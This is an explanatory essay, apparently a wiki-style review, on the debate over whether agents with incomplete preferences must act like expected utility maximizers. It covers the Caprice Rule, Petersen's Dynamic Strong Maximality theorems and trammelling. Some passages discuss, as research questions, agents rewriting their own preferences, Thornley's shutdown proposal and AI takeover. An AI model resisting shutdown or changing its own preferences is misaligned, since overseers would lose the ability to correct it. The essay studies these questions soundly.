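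1. **Strongly incomplete preferences leave room for improvement.** Add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. The first makes C more common and the second makes it less common. Set both probabilities to 1 and see whether C has become more or less common than it was originally, then lower whichever probability is responsible until C is back where it started. What remains is a shift from A to B. (In the example, two full waivers make anchovy too rare, so David's is the one to lower.)
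2. **Preferences that aren't strongly incomplete have a utility function.** Put states in the same group if the system has no preference between them. Suppose it prefers B to A, and C is in A's group. It must have a preference between B and C, or the three would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer C to B, because then it would also prefer C to A. So it prefers B to everything in A's group. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and numbering them from worst to best gives the utilities.
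3. **Only a utility maximizer has no reason to change.** As long as the preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract would improve the outcome. The system stops signing contracts only when no such improvement is left.

They concluded that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". The second step yields a ranking of states but not of gambles, so the system may still not be an expected utility maximizer. One reader raised the independence axiom and got the reply "I don't know".

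Wentworth and Lorell presented this argument as a sketch and listed several problems with it. One is that a good trader sometimes accepts something it likes less in order to trade it for something better later. If the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians who will trade their sausage pizza for mushroom, John and David should want mushroom pizza even though neither likes it much. The proof could use each pizza's value in later trades instead of its utility, but that value changes. It falls as trading time runs out, or if the vegetarians turn out to be rarer than expected, so the contract would have to specify a policy for updating on such news.

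John and David might also disagree about which offers are likely. Then there may be no probabilities that both accept, although side bets could perhaps make up the difference. If there are many gaps to close, they have to bargain over which contract to sign, and bargaining can break down. A commenter cited the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that rational traders with private information can't always complete worthwhile deals.

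The most important problem in the replies was what Wentworth and Lorell called "inconsistent myopia". Their committee never looks ahead while trading but does look ahead when signing the contract. They suggested that this makes sense if something outside the committee sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or the process that trains a neural network.

### The Caprice Rule

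Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that it considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Under this "myopic veto rule", as he called it, the agent turns down any offer that one of its utility functions ranks below what it has now, regardless of what might come later.

He agreed that the veto rule is bad, and had said so in his February post. The rule fails in the single-sweetening money pump, where an agent that starts with the egg can trade it for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. An agent following the rule refuses to give up the egg, so it ends up with the egg alone when it could have had the egg and a dollar.

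Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule instead, borrowing the name from the philosopher Brian Weatherson's rule for people who have several probability functions. The agent compares whole sequences of trades by their results. It rules out a sequence if the result of another available one is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It then chooses freely among the rest.

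This rule includes Thornley's earlier policy of never settling for something strictly worse than an option already turned down, and extends it to options the agent could still reach. In the single-sweetening pump, that rules out keeping the egg. The agent trades the egg for the album, then either keeps the album or takes the egg plus a dollar. The agent's preferences still have a gap, and a contract would change nothing further, because the rule has already moved the probability from the egg to the egg plus a dollar.

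In the pizza example, an agent that compared the rows of the table above before trading would reject the vetoes for the same reason as John and David.

Another LessWrong post, published three days after Wentworth and Lorell's, gives an even simpler example, in which an agent called Atticus is a committee of two members, one who prefers A to B and one who prefers B to A. Someone offers to swap Atticus's A for B plus a dollar, and then B for A plus a dollar. Accepting both swaps would leave Atticus with A again and two dollars more, but the first member vetoes the first swap and the second member vetoes the second. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because both members would gain if neither used the veto but each is tempted to use it. It concludes that agents with incomplete preferences generally pass up sure gains.

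A reader objected that being able to model every such agent as a committee doesn't show that every such agent acts like this one. An agent with a gap between A and B could accept both swaps and keep the two dollars. Someone replied that the committee was meant to describe only the agent's behaviour, not its internal parts. But the dispute is about behaviour. Refusing to move without unanimous consent is only one way an agent with a gap might act, and that refusal costs Atticus the money.

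### Agents that can't see what is coming

The Caprice Rule works only if the agent knows that the better option is coming. Thornley argued that this limit doesn't help the case for completeness. If the agent foresees the chance to get the egg plus a dollar, then by following the rule it takes the route that leads there. If it doesn't foresee the chance, it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He compared an agent in this second case to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

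One commenter pointed out that this reasoning would also excuse circular preferences. A short-sighted agent that pays a penny for each swap around a circle of pizzas satisfies its current preference every time, so it has no reason to change. The commenter thought we expect advanced agents to avoid this because something outside them, such as a training process, has penalized their losses.

This is a good objection to one half of the dilemma, but it also changes the argument. As Thornley understood the traditional version, an advanced agent notices for itself that it must act like an expected utility maximizer to avoid dominated strategies. Wentworth and Lorell instead showed how a far-sighted designer might improve a short-sighted agent, which Thornley called "a cool result in its own right".

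Wentworth thought Thornley had misdescribed the difficulty, which is that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. When he and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't know if anyone will later offer them pepperoni. He suspected that the Caprice Rule looked good only because Thornley's examples used small decision trees in which the agent knows everything that could happen.

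Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will offer the egg plus a dollar in exchange for the album, and the agent would accept with probability p. Then giving up the egg is a lottery that gives the agent the egg plus a dollar with probability p/2 and the album otherwise. If the agent prefers one of the two, the lottery or the egg, it picks that one. If it prefers neither, he said, it can pick either without following a dominated strategy.

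Another commenter disagreed about the last case and suggested that keeping the egg is a dominated strategy. Keeping it sometimes leaves the agent with less than the egg plus a dollar, and the rest of the time the agent has no preference between what it gets and what it could have got.

Thornley's counterexample is a choice between careers. A person cares about love of the work and about money but hasn't settled how to weigh them. Love gets a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and money gets the rest. Accounting scores 0 for love and 10 for money, accounting with a raise scores 0 and 11, and music scores 10 and 0. Should this person give up accounting for a 90% chance of music and a 10% chance of accounting with a raise?

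On average, the gamble scores 9 for love and 1.1 for money. With a weight of 0.6 on love, the gamble is worth 5.84 and accounting is worth 4. With a weight of 0.4, the gamble is worth 4.26 and accounting is worth 6. The better option depends on the weight, so the person has no preference between them. Turning down the gamble is reasonable, because taking it would probably mean giving up a good salary for a job that pays badly. Thornley added that an agent that always preferred gambles of this kind would have circular preferences.

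I think Thornley is right. The album may well be worse than the egg in some respect the agent cares about, so keeping the egg isn't a dominated strategy. The commenter later accepted that an agent following the Caprice Rule has no reason to modify itself.

### Two money pumps at once

Thornley also doubted that a far-sighted designer would always want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. Suppose the agent will face one of two money pumps, each with probability 0.5, and both begin with a choice between A and B. In one pump, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of following a dominated strategy is

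0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer can commit the agent to always choosing A or always choosing B, but that only changes p, and the answer is 0.5 for every p.

If the A+ pump has probability 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, committing the agent to B lowers its chance of passing up a sure gain only to 0.4. To do better, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule. Always choosing B also prevents the agent from ever ending up with A or B+.

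The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the agent's first choice. Wentworth and Lorell were comparing whole distributions of outcomes, and by that measure a designer can still help. Suppose, as before, that the two pumps are equally likely, and that the agent tosses a coin whenever it faces a gap, including when someone offers it A+ for B or B+ for A. It then ends up with A or B with probability 3/8 each, and A+ or B+ with probability 1/8 each.

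Suppose the designer now makes the agent indifferent between A and B, so that it always accepts A+ for B and B+ for A. Each of the four outcomes then has probability 1/4. This change shifts a probability of 1/8 from A to A+ and another 1/8 from B to B+, which is an improvement by the agent's original preferences, even though the chance of a mistaken first choice is still 0.5. The agent's preferences among these four options are now complete.

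### Choices that can't be undone

The contract works only if the agents can pass through a middle option on the way to a better one, which isn't always possible. One commenter gave a version of the pizza example in which John prefers freedom to prison and prison to death, even if David is dead. Neither man would give his life for the other's. Suppose John is in prison and David is dead. The contract would have to move them first to an outcome where John is dead and David is alive, and then to one where John is free and David is dead. Both moves require bringing someone back to life, which no contract can arrange.

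The reply was that the relevant offers have zero probability in this case, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument didn't cover such cases. Completing the agent's preferences would then add a preference it never acts on, so it would be neutral about the change. That supports a weaker claim, but the agent has nothing to gain from the change.

The commenter didn't think every irreversible choice was like that. Suppose John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat may come with room for one. The choice is real, but neither would agree to give up the place, and the commenter expected one of them to kill the other. Many ordinary decisions about how to live also permanently rule out the alternatives.

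A reply to the post about Atticus goes further and defends turning down the free money. In its example, John is going to have children and has no preference among the ones he might have. Once they are born, an all-powerful being offers to rewind time and give him different children plus half a cent. John would refuse, and by the committee's standard he would be passing up a gain. He could avoid that by taking a pill now that makes him permanently indifferent, but he would then accept the offer and erase his own children for half a cent.

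Someone objected that the committee was a poor model for this case, because erasing a person who exists is much worse than never creating them. That is true, so John's refusal reflects something he values. An outsider who sees an agent keep what it has can't tell from that alone whether the agent is wasting an opportunity.

### What training might favour

When choices are reversible and offers come often, a process that rewards good results favors changing a short-sighted agent that keeps vetoing trades. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that tend to improve the network's score. Thornley conceded that this kind of training might make complete preferences hard to avoid, and said he was still working out whether it would.

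But training could instead teach the agent to look ahead, without completing its preferences. One commenter found it odd to imagine an agent optimized hard enough to stop following dominated strategies but still short-sighted. Thornley added that a designer might have reason to change complete preferences too. A short-sighted agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom won't trade pepperoni for mushroom when the vegetarians are in town, so its designer might commit it to doing so. He concluded that the benefit comes from making commitments for an agent that can't plan, whether or not its preferences are complete.

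Wentworth also noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent was neutral about completing its preferences and never wanted to keep them incomplete. Thornley conceded this was a serious limitation. An agent has a reason to protect its strict preferences, because if they were reversed, it would later make choices it now considers bad. But if it turns a gap between the egg and the album into a preference for the egg, it will later choose the egg over the album, which it was already willing to do.

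Thornley still listed this as an open problem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), but suggested a possible answer. Rewriting its own preferences would probably use up some of an agent's resources, and the agents he wants to build would get nothing they value in return, so they would leave the gaps in their preferences alone. Even if he is right, a training process could still close those gaps.

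## Has it been proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated plans?

Yes, it has been proved for agents that follow a suitable rule and have thought of the choices they might face. Thornley had answered Wentworth and Lorell with a rule and some small examples, which left it unclear how generally the rule worked. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves general theorems and rejects the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with preferential gaps pursue dominated strategies. Thornley and Wentworth both commented on drafts of the paper.

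Petersen sets two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it, meaning its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. An agent is *opportunistic* if it also never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences permit it. The owner of the Fabergé egg who tosses a coin at every offer is unexploitable, because nothing compels the losing trades, but not opportunistic, because the owner sometimes makes them. Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, so opportunism is the standard that needs proving.

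### A weaker condition than transitivity

Thornley's proof assumed that strict preferences are transitive. Petersen mostly assumes a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed in 1976. It requires that if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁, so no cycle of "at least as preferred as" contains a strict preference.

Two people both prefer onion pizza to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom. The first is indifferent between onion and mushroom, so their preferences form a circle, and Gustafsson's money pump works on them even if they plan ahead. The second has a preferential gap between onion and mushroom. Their preferences aren't transitive, but they are Suzumura consistent because they contain no circle.

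Preferences meet this condition exactly when someone could fill in the gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking without changing any existing preference. The condition is weaker than transitivity only for incomplete preferences, since the two are equivalent for complete ones.

### Strong maximality

The usual rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, called maximality, permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available one. Petersen uses a stricter rule, strong maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first discards every option that maximality forbids. Then it discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option, and repeats this until nothing is left to discard.

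Suppose someone is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, prefers onion to anchovy, and has a preferential gap between onion and mushroom. Maximality permits both onion and mushroom. Strong maximality permits only onion, because mushroom is no better than anchovy, and anchovy is worse than onion. The two rules always agree when preferences are transitive. In this example, transitivity would require the person to prefer onion to mushroom, so both rules would permit only onion.

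Strong maximality could discard every option. If someone prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom but is indifferent between onion and mushroom, the rule first discards pineapple and mushroom, because each is worse than another option. It then discards onion, because onion is exactly as good as mushroom, and no options remain. Bradley proved that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the person's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

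### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Strong maximality alone doesn't keep the owner of the egg from losing a dollar. After swapping the egg for the album, the owner has to choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. The owner has a preferential gap between these two options, so the rule permits either one.

Petersen's solution is Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), which applies to plans. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach, including choices it reaches only by chance. At any point, DSM permits a plan if it meets two conditions:

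- The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

The second requirement, which we can call the memory condition, works only if "more choiceworthy" means that the other plan was strongly maximal at the start and this one was not. Petersen's summary says the rule excludes plans that another such plan "strictly dominated", but taken literally, that wording is too weak. The album never dominated the egg minus a dollar, so the owner could still make both trades.

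Here is how DSM works in the two standard money pumps, where the agent starts with the egg and can swap it for the album:

| | Single-souring | Single-sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| Second offer, in return for the album | Egg minus $1 | Egg plus $1 |
| Strongly maximal at the start | Egg, album | Album, egg plus $1 |
| Strongly maximal after the first swap | Album, egg minus $1 | Album, egg plus $1 |
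| DSM permits after the first swap | Album | Album, egg plus $1 |

In the souring case, the memory condition stops the agent from accepting the second offer. In the sweetening case, strong maximality at the start already stops the agent from keeping the plain egg, so the memory condition rules out nothing further.

Unlike Thornley's policy, DSM can't leave the agent without a permissible option. If an agent has mistakenly turned down both the egg and the album, and only the soured versions remain, DSM permits either one, because neither was acceptable at the start and so neither was more choiceworthy than the other. The memory condition only narrows the options that the agent's preferences leave open, so DSM never requires an agent to act against its preferences.

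Like Thornley's policy, the memory condition conflicts with Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability. Petersen's theorems concern how well an agent does if it follows DSM. They don't settle whether rationality requires agents to follow Gustafsson's principle.

### Three ways to plan

Philosophers disagree about how an agent should handle a series of choices, so Petersen considers the three standard approaches separately. A *naive* agent looks ahead, picks an acceptable plan and starts on it, but reconsiders at every step. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later and considers only plans that it would actually carry out. A *resolute* agent picks a plan and sticks to it. There are six main results:

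| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong maximality, without looking ahead | No chance events | The agent is unexploitable |
| 2 | Naive, with DSM | No chance events | The agent is opportunistic |
| 3 | Naive, with DSM | Chance events whose probabilities don't depend on later plans | The plans acceptable later are those acceptable at the start |
| 4 | Sophisticated, with strong maximality | General | The agent may fail to be opportunistic |
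| 5 | Sophisticated, with DSM | No chance events | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticated, with DSM | Any chance events | The plans acceptable later are those acceptable at the start |

Proposition 1 follows almost directly from Suzumura consistency. To force a loss, a trader needs a chain of swaps that the agent's preferences compel, ending in something strictly worse than what the agent began with. Together with the agent's strict preference for what it began with, such a chain would form a cycle, and Suzumura consistency rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. The agent therefore doesn't need foresight to avoid a forced loss.

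Proposition 2 takes more work, but its proof is short enough to sketch for an agent that follows DSM from the start:

1. Taking options away never makes a strongly maximal option unacceptable. Anything that could eliminate it from the smaller set was already present in the larger one.
2. Suppose the agent is following a plan that was acceptable at the start. When it reaches a later choice, it has fewer options, so by step 1 the plan is still strongly maximal. The plan also meets the memory condition, because no plan can have been more choiceworthy than one that was acceptable at the start.
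3. Suppose that DSM now also permits a plan that was *not* acceptable at the start. The plan from step 2 is still available and was more choiceworthy, so the memory condition forbids the new plan. That is a contradiction.
4. So however often the agent reconsiders, it can only switch between plans that were acceptable at the start, and it ends up with an outcome that was strongly maximal in the whole tree.

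### Adding chance

To deal with chance, Petersen builds on a framework that Bradley developed from the Bolker-Jeffrey theory. A set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, and the agent prefers one plan to another only if all of them agree. Bradley's theory also allows for several sets of probabilities, but Petersen assumes that the agent has precise beliefs, so every gap in its preferences comes from its values. Each utility function ranks gambles by their average utility. The theorems therefore don't cover an agent with the Allais preferences, and they show that an agent can do without completeness but not that it can also do without independence.

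Petersen also assumes that preferences are stable, meaning that the agent doesn't come to prefer a different way of continuing just because it has moved further along the tree.

Proposition 3 requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Suppose the agent will reach a certain choice with probability 0.3, and one way of continuing from there is better than another on every one of its utility functions. On each function, switching to the better continuation improves the whole plan by 0.3 times the difference between the two, so a plan with the worse continuation can't have been acceptable at the start. This reasoning fails if switching also changes the probability of reaching the choice.

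A numerical example makes it clearer what the agent gains from this. Suppose the owner of the egg has two utility functions:

| | Egg | Egg minus $1 | Album |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second utility function | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The owner can keep the egg or swap it for the album. After a swap, there is a 95% chance that the trader will offer the egg minus a dollar for the album. A plan to swap and then accept any offer is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 on the first function and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on the second. Keeping the egg is worth more on both, at 10 and 1. The plan was therefore never acceptable, so if the owner swaps and the offer comes, the memory condition requires the owner to refuse it.

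If the chance of an offer is 50%, the same plan is worth 4.5 and 5. Keeping the egg is worth 10 and 1, and swapping but refusing any offer is worth 0 and 10. Neither alternative is better than the plan on both functions, so DSM permits the owner to accept the offer. An agent that meets Petersen's standard can therefore start with an egg and end up with the same egg and a dollar less. This isn't a *sure* loss, because the owner had an even chance of ending up with the album.

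The owner could do better on both functions by tossing a fair coin, keeping the egg on heads and permanently swapping it for the album on tails. This plan has an expected value of 5 on one function and 5.5 on the other. If the tree includes this option, DSM forbids the plan of always swapping and accepting. The theorems compare a plan only with the other plans in the tree, so the agent's protection depends on which plans the agent considers.

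### Why backward induction needs DSM

A sophisticated agent normally uses backward induction, but if it has a preferential gap between its final options, it can't predict which it would choose. In 1995, Rabinowicz proposed solving the decision tree separately for each option the agent might take and then comparing the solutions.

This "splitting" procedure handles the single-souring pump. If the egg's owner expects to keep the album after swapping for it, they can reasonably keep the egg or swap it. If they expect to then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, keeping the egg is better. The owner doesn't plan to make both trades in either case.

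Splitting can still fail with strong maximality, as Proposition 4 states, because backward induction compares only a few options at a time. Consider the person who is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, prefers onion to anchovy, and has a gap between onion and mushroom. They can take a mushroom pizza now or move on to a choice between anchovy and onion. At the second choice they would take onion, so at the first they compare only mushroom with onion and may take either. Strong maximality would rule out mushroom if anchovy were still in the comparison.

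DSM fixes this because the memory condition uses the full initial menu, which includes anchovy. On that menu, onion is strongly maximal and mushroom isn't, so the person must choose onion. The fault is subtle, since the person doesn't prefer onion to mushroom, and it arises only when preferences are intransitive. Without chance events, an agent with transitive preferences can use splitting and ordinary maximality and still end up with an outcome that no available outcome beats.

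Proposition 6 extends the result to cases where probabilities do depend on later plans. Petersen's example is a sequential version of Newcomb's problem. In one form, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the money, to leave $1,000 in a second box. A naive agent plans to leave the $1,000, then sees the million and takes both. A sophisticated agent knows in advance that it would take both, so it never adopts a plan it will later abandon.

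The sophisticated agent is consistent but still doesn't get rich, because the predictor also foresees that it would take both boxes and leaves the large one empty. The same thing happens to a sophisticated agent with complete preferences, so Petersen concludes that incompleteness isn't the cause of the agent's poor result.

### Resolute agents

A resolute agent can get the million. It chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later has to act against its preferences at the time. AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of this called "updatelessness". Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, because an agent that never departs from its original plan can't end up following one it would have rejected at the start.

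The idea goes back to Edward McClennen's work in 1990, and its use against dominated strategies is older than the dispute about AI. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) argues that a decision maker can depart from expected utility maximization and still avoid dominated strategies by being consistent over time. A fundamental problem it identifies is whether people are psychologically capable of sticking to such plans. That may be less of a problem for a machine, since its designers could perhaps build the commitment in. Gustafsson devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* to attacking the rationality of resolute choice. Petersen's other results don't depend on whether resolute choice is rational, because naive and sophisticated agents using DSM never have to act against their preferences.

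### Where the contract argument fails

When a reader asked where Wentworth and Lorell had gone wrong, Petersen answered that they had assumed a particular decision rule without saying so. The rule amounts to what Thornley had called the myopic veto rule. In Petersen's version, the agent looks only one step ahead, and if that step leads to another choice, the agent treats it as leading to some default outcome.

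On this diagnosis, their argument shows that one way of choosing with incomplete preferences is wasteful. To conclude that every undominated agent maximizes utility, they would need to show that every other way is wasteful too, and DSM is a counterexample.

Wentworth suspected that Thornley's rule looked good only because his examples were small. Petersen replied that the theorems apply to decision trees of any size or complexity, as long as the tree faithfully represents the agent's situation and the agent chooses by the right rule.

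This answers the suspicion in principle, but applying the rule could take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose that in each round the agent accepts or refuses an offer, and then a coin lands heads or tails. The agent has 2 possible plans for one round, 8 for two rounds, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. An agent with complete preferences can avoid listing them by working backwards and keeping only the best value at each point. An agent with incomplete preferences may have to keep many plans that it can't compare. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* similarly concludes that working backwards is at best an auxiliary tool for resolute agents, because their choices depend on parts of the decision tree they have left behind.

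### Unforeseen choices

An agent can be uncertain which offers will come and still satisfy the assumptions of Propositions 3 and 6, as long as it assigns each possibility a probability. The guarantees don't cover offers it never considered. If the owner of the egg doesn't realize that the album could lead to the egg plus a dollar, DSM permits keeping the egg and missing the dollar. Petersen attributes this to the agent's ignorance, since an agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album could make the same mistake.

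But Suzumura consistency is too weak to protect an agent from some unexpected choices. The person from the earlier example prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but has a gap between onion and mushroom. Offered onion or mushroom, they choose mushroom, and then someone unexpectedly offers them pineapple in exchange. They can no longer get onion, the only strongly maximal pizza of the three. Someone who filled the gap consistently would have preferred onion to mushroom and taken onion at the start. Petersen therefore requires transitive preferences when the agent may face choices it hasn't thought of.

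Petersen has since written a journal article, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen's website lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the article identifies the most permissive choice rule of a certain kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. Transitivity is a stronger assumption than Suzumura consistency, which most of the 2023 results rely on. The 2023 post links to an updated paper with precise statements and proofs, but Petersen warns that most of the post's main text does not reflect those revisions.

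### The theorems and training

Petersen's theorems apply to agents that already have suitable preferences and follow DSM. They don't establish whether anyone can train such an agent, or whether training would preserve its preferential gaps. Training rewards an AI according to its designers' measure of success, while opportunism concerns the agent's own preferences. If the designers give one point for an album and two for an egg, an agent with a preferential gap between the two can follow DSM and still lose a point by choosing the album. Further training would then push it towards always choosing the egg, even though it had never passed up anything it preferred.

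## Do such agents end up acting as if their preferences were complete?

Over a single run of choices, such agents usually act as if their preferences were complete. If an agent avoids money pumps by remembering what it turned down, some utility function typically fits the choices it makes. Several of Thornley's critics concluded that he had described an expected utility maximizer. But such an agent can still differ from an expected utility maximizer in what it would do if it faced the same choice again, or if someone charged it for a swap. Much of the later debate was about whether those differences matter.

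Charlie Steiner raised the objection in the comments on EJT's original post. He distinguished how an agent represents its preferences internally from how its behaviour looks to others. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg swaps it for the wedding album and then refuses to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Internally, the owner has a preferential gap and remembers the swap, but to an observer the owner seems to value the egg and the album equally, and both above the egg minus a dollar, which is an ordinary complete ranking.

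Steiner added that people may never see the gap in the agent's preferences. If they don't control the order in which the agent considers its options, or if it has already run long enough to encounter every option they might offer, its preferences will seem complete to them from the start. Thornley called these "great points" and said he was still working out his view.

Lucius Bushnaq went further, arguing that decision theory treats agents as black boxes that take in information and produce decisions. In his view, it makes no difference whether an agent ranked all its options in advance or decides as it goes along. If we can describe its behaviour as maximizing a utility function, it has complete preferences in the only sense that matters for decision theory.

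### Flavours or sequences of trades

Thornley's reply resembled Ngo's point that the traveller may just like round trips. An agent might pay to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It has a reason to change if it cares about flavours, but not if it wanted that sequence of trades. So we can't predict whether it will change unless we say what its preferences are about. Yet the coherence argument was supposed to let us predict that agents who don't look like maximizers will change until they do.

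Thornley argued that once we specify what an agent's preferences are about, we can detect violations of completeness without looking inside the agent. For example, if the agent cares about eggs, albums and dollars, we can offer it the same choices on many separate occasions and look for a pattern of choices that no utility function fits.

Bushnaq's test is too easy to pass if preferences can be about anything, because any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories, as Shah showed with the example of a twitching robot. Even the pizza eater who pays three cents to end up with the same slice passes. A critic who uses preferences over whole histories to describe Thornley's agent as a maximizer therefore can't also use the money pump to argue against circular preferences.

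Defenders of coherence arguments have mostly accepted that the arguments must be restricted, whether to final states, as in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, or to the preferences an agent actually has, as Grace argued. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* limits them to creatures whose choices might thwart their own preferences. Such restrictions let the theory make predictions, but they also make it possible for an agent to have a visible gap in its preferences.

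### Preferences over actions

A forum post from May 2026 drew a more practical lesson from the same fact, arguing that an AI can maximize a utility function without trying to take over the world, because its preferences can be about its own actions as well as their results.

Suppose a trading program maximizes profit, even if that means breaking the law. We can give a second program a utility of 1 for copying the first whenever the first would act legally, 1 for making no trades whenever the first would break the law, and 0 for anything else. The second program maximizes expected utility and matches the first at legal trading, but it gains no utility from trading illegally. Preferences over histories can also include rules that depend on memory, such as never being the first to cheat a partner, or Thornley's policy about options already turned down.

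A utility function like this is easy to write down, but training a program to have it may be hard. A trader's profits are known every day, while courts can take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The author suggested training the profit-seeker first and then another program to imitate it except where it breaks the rules, which might very roughly double the cost. The author admitted that this wouldn't help if the profit-seeker were capable enough to do serious damage before anyone copied it. The author also didn't know how to check that a very advanced AI would keep its preferences over actions.

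The post concluded that people should argue directly about which agents are easier to train and more attractive to use. That seems right, and it makes Bushnaq's point less important. Calling Thornley's agent a utility maximizer doesn't make it dangerous. It would matter much more if the gaps in the agent's preferences stopped affecting what it does.

### Trammelling

An agent might start with preferential gaps but lose them in practice through repeated choice, until it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. In the last part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen tries to show that this won't happen, or at least not completely, to agents that follow the paper's rule, DSM.

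The argument begins with Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. Petersen and Eric Chen, who co-wrote this part, imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way. If it walks towards the water, that doesn't show that it prefers water to hay.

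They say the same about the egg's owner, who swaps the egg for the album and then reliably refuses to trade it for the egg minus a dollar. DSM never permitted the egg minus a dollar, so the owner can refuse it without preferring the album. The swap also didn't rule out any permitted outcome that the owner could still get, and Petersen counts trammelling only when repeated choice shrinks the list of permitted options.

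But the owner's history does change what the owner will do. An owner who has always had the album might swap it for the egg minus a dollar, but one who gave up the egg for the album will not. In a later exchange, Thornley agreed that agents with gaps in their preferences act in money pumps as if they had completed them. He thought this might be harmless, partly because an "as if" preference may lack other features of a real one. For example, the owner might reliably choose the album over the egg minus a dollar but be unwilling to pay anything to get the album.

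### Options the agent did not foresee

This defence depends on a plan the agent made at the start, so it doesn't cover possibilities the agent never considered. Suppose the owner picks the album over the egg and expects no further choices. Then someone offers to swap the album back for the egg. The offer adds no new outcome, and the owner may accept or refuse it, so the gap in the owner's preferences remains.

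Now suppose the unexpected offer is the egg minus a dollar. The owner has never compared all three outcomes at once. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by having the agent look back at everything it knew it could have had. Under the extended rule, the owner must refuse, because the egg was available earlier without the loss of a dollar. The owner will therefore reliably choose the album over the egg minus a dollar despite the gap between them, and Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

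Petersen proves limits on how far it can go, for decisions without chance events:

| Result | Conditions | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 7 | No new outcomes appear | The agent can still choose freely among the outcomes that were acceptable at the start |
| Proposition 8 | New outcomes may appear, and preferences are transitive | The agent can choose freely among outcomes with gaps between them, if it prefers no other outcome to any of them, including those it passed up |
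| Proposition 9 | Outcomes also fall into "comparability classes" | There are at least as many outcomes between which choice stays free as there are classes |
| Corollary 2 | Same as Proposition 9 | If the best outcomes of several classes are available, the agent can choose freely among at least that many outcomes |

(Petersen's discussion also cites a Proposition 10, which is apparently Corollary 2 under another number.)

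A comparability class is a group of outcomes that the agent can rank against each other but not against anything outside the group. Suppose a collector has eggs, albums and watches to choose from, and each item comes with zero to four whole dollars. The collector can rank two items of the same kind by the money that comes with them, but can't rank items of different kinds. There are then fifteen outcomes in three classes of five. Each of the three pairs of classes has 5 × 5 = 25 gaps, or pairs of outcomes the collector can't rank, which makes 75 gaps in total.

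Proposition 9 guarantees that the collector can always choose freely among the best egg, the best album and the best watch. That protects three of the 75 gaps, and the other 72 may survive without a guarantee. For example, a collector who turned down the egg with four dollars for an album with two dollars will refuse to swap that album for an egg with three. Petersen (2024) presented the result in an Oxford talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, as an upper limit on how far a complete ranking can explain the agent's behaviour. That limit is quite high for the collector because the theorem protects so few of the gaps.

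This matters less than you would expect from the numbers if the best outcome in each class is usually available, because the collector will then choose among those three outcomes anyway. It matters more if earlier choices have made the best outcomes unavailable.

The classes also require that options in different classes stay incomparable no matter how much money is added to either. The owner of the original egg can't rank it against the album, but would presumably prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. The egg plus a million is then comparable with both the egg and the album, which are not comparable with each other, so the three can't be sorted into classes. Proposition 9 therefore doesn't apply to the example that started the debate, though Proposition 8 still does. Thornley's shutdown proposal fits Proposition 9 better because its incomparable options are meant to stay incomparable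 however good either one is.

Petersen left cases with both unforeseen options and chance events for later work. Petersen also warned that the argument about the mule is conceptual and might not convince sceptical readers.

### "Frontloads all the trammelling"

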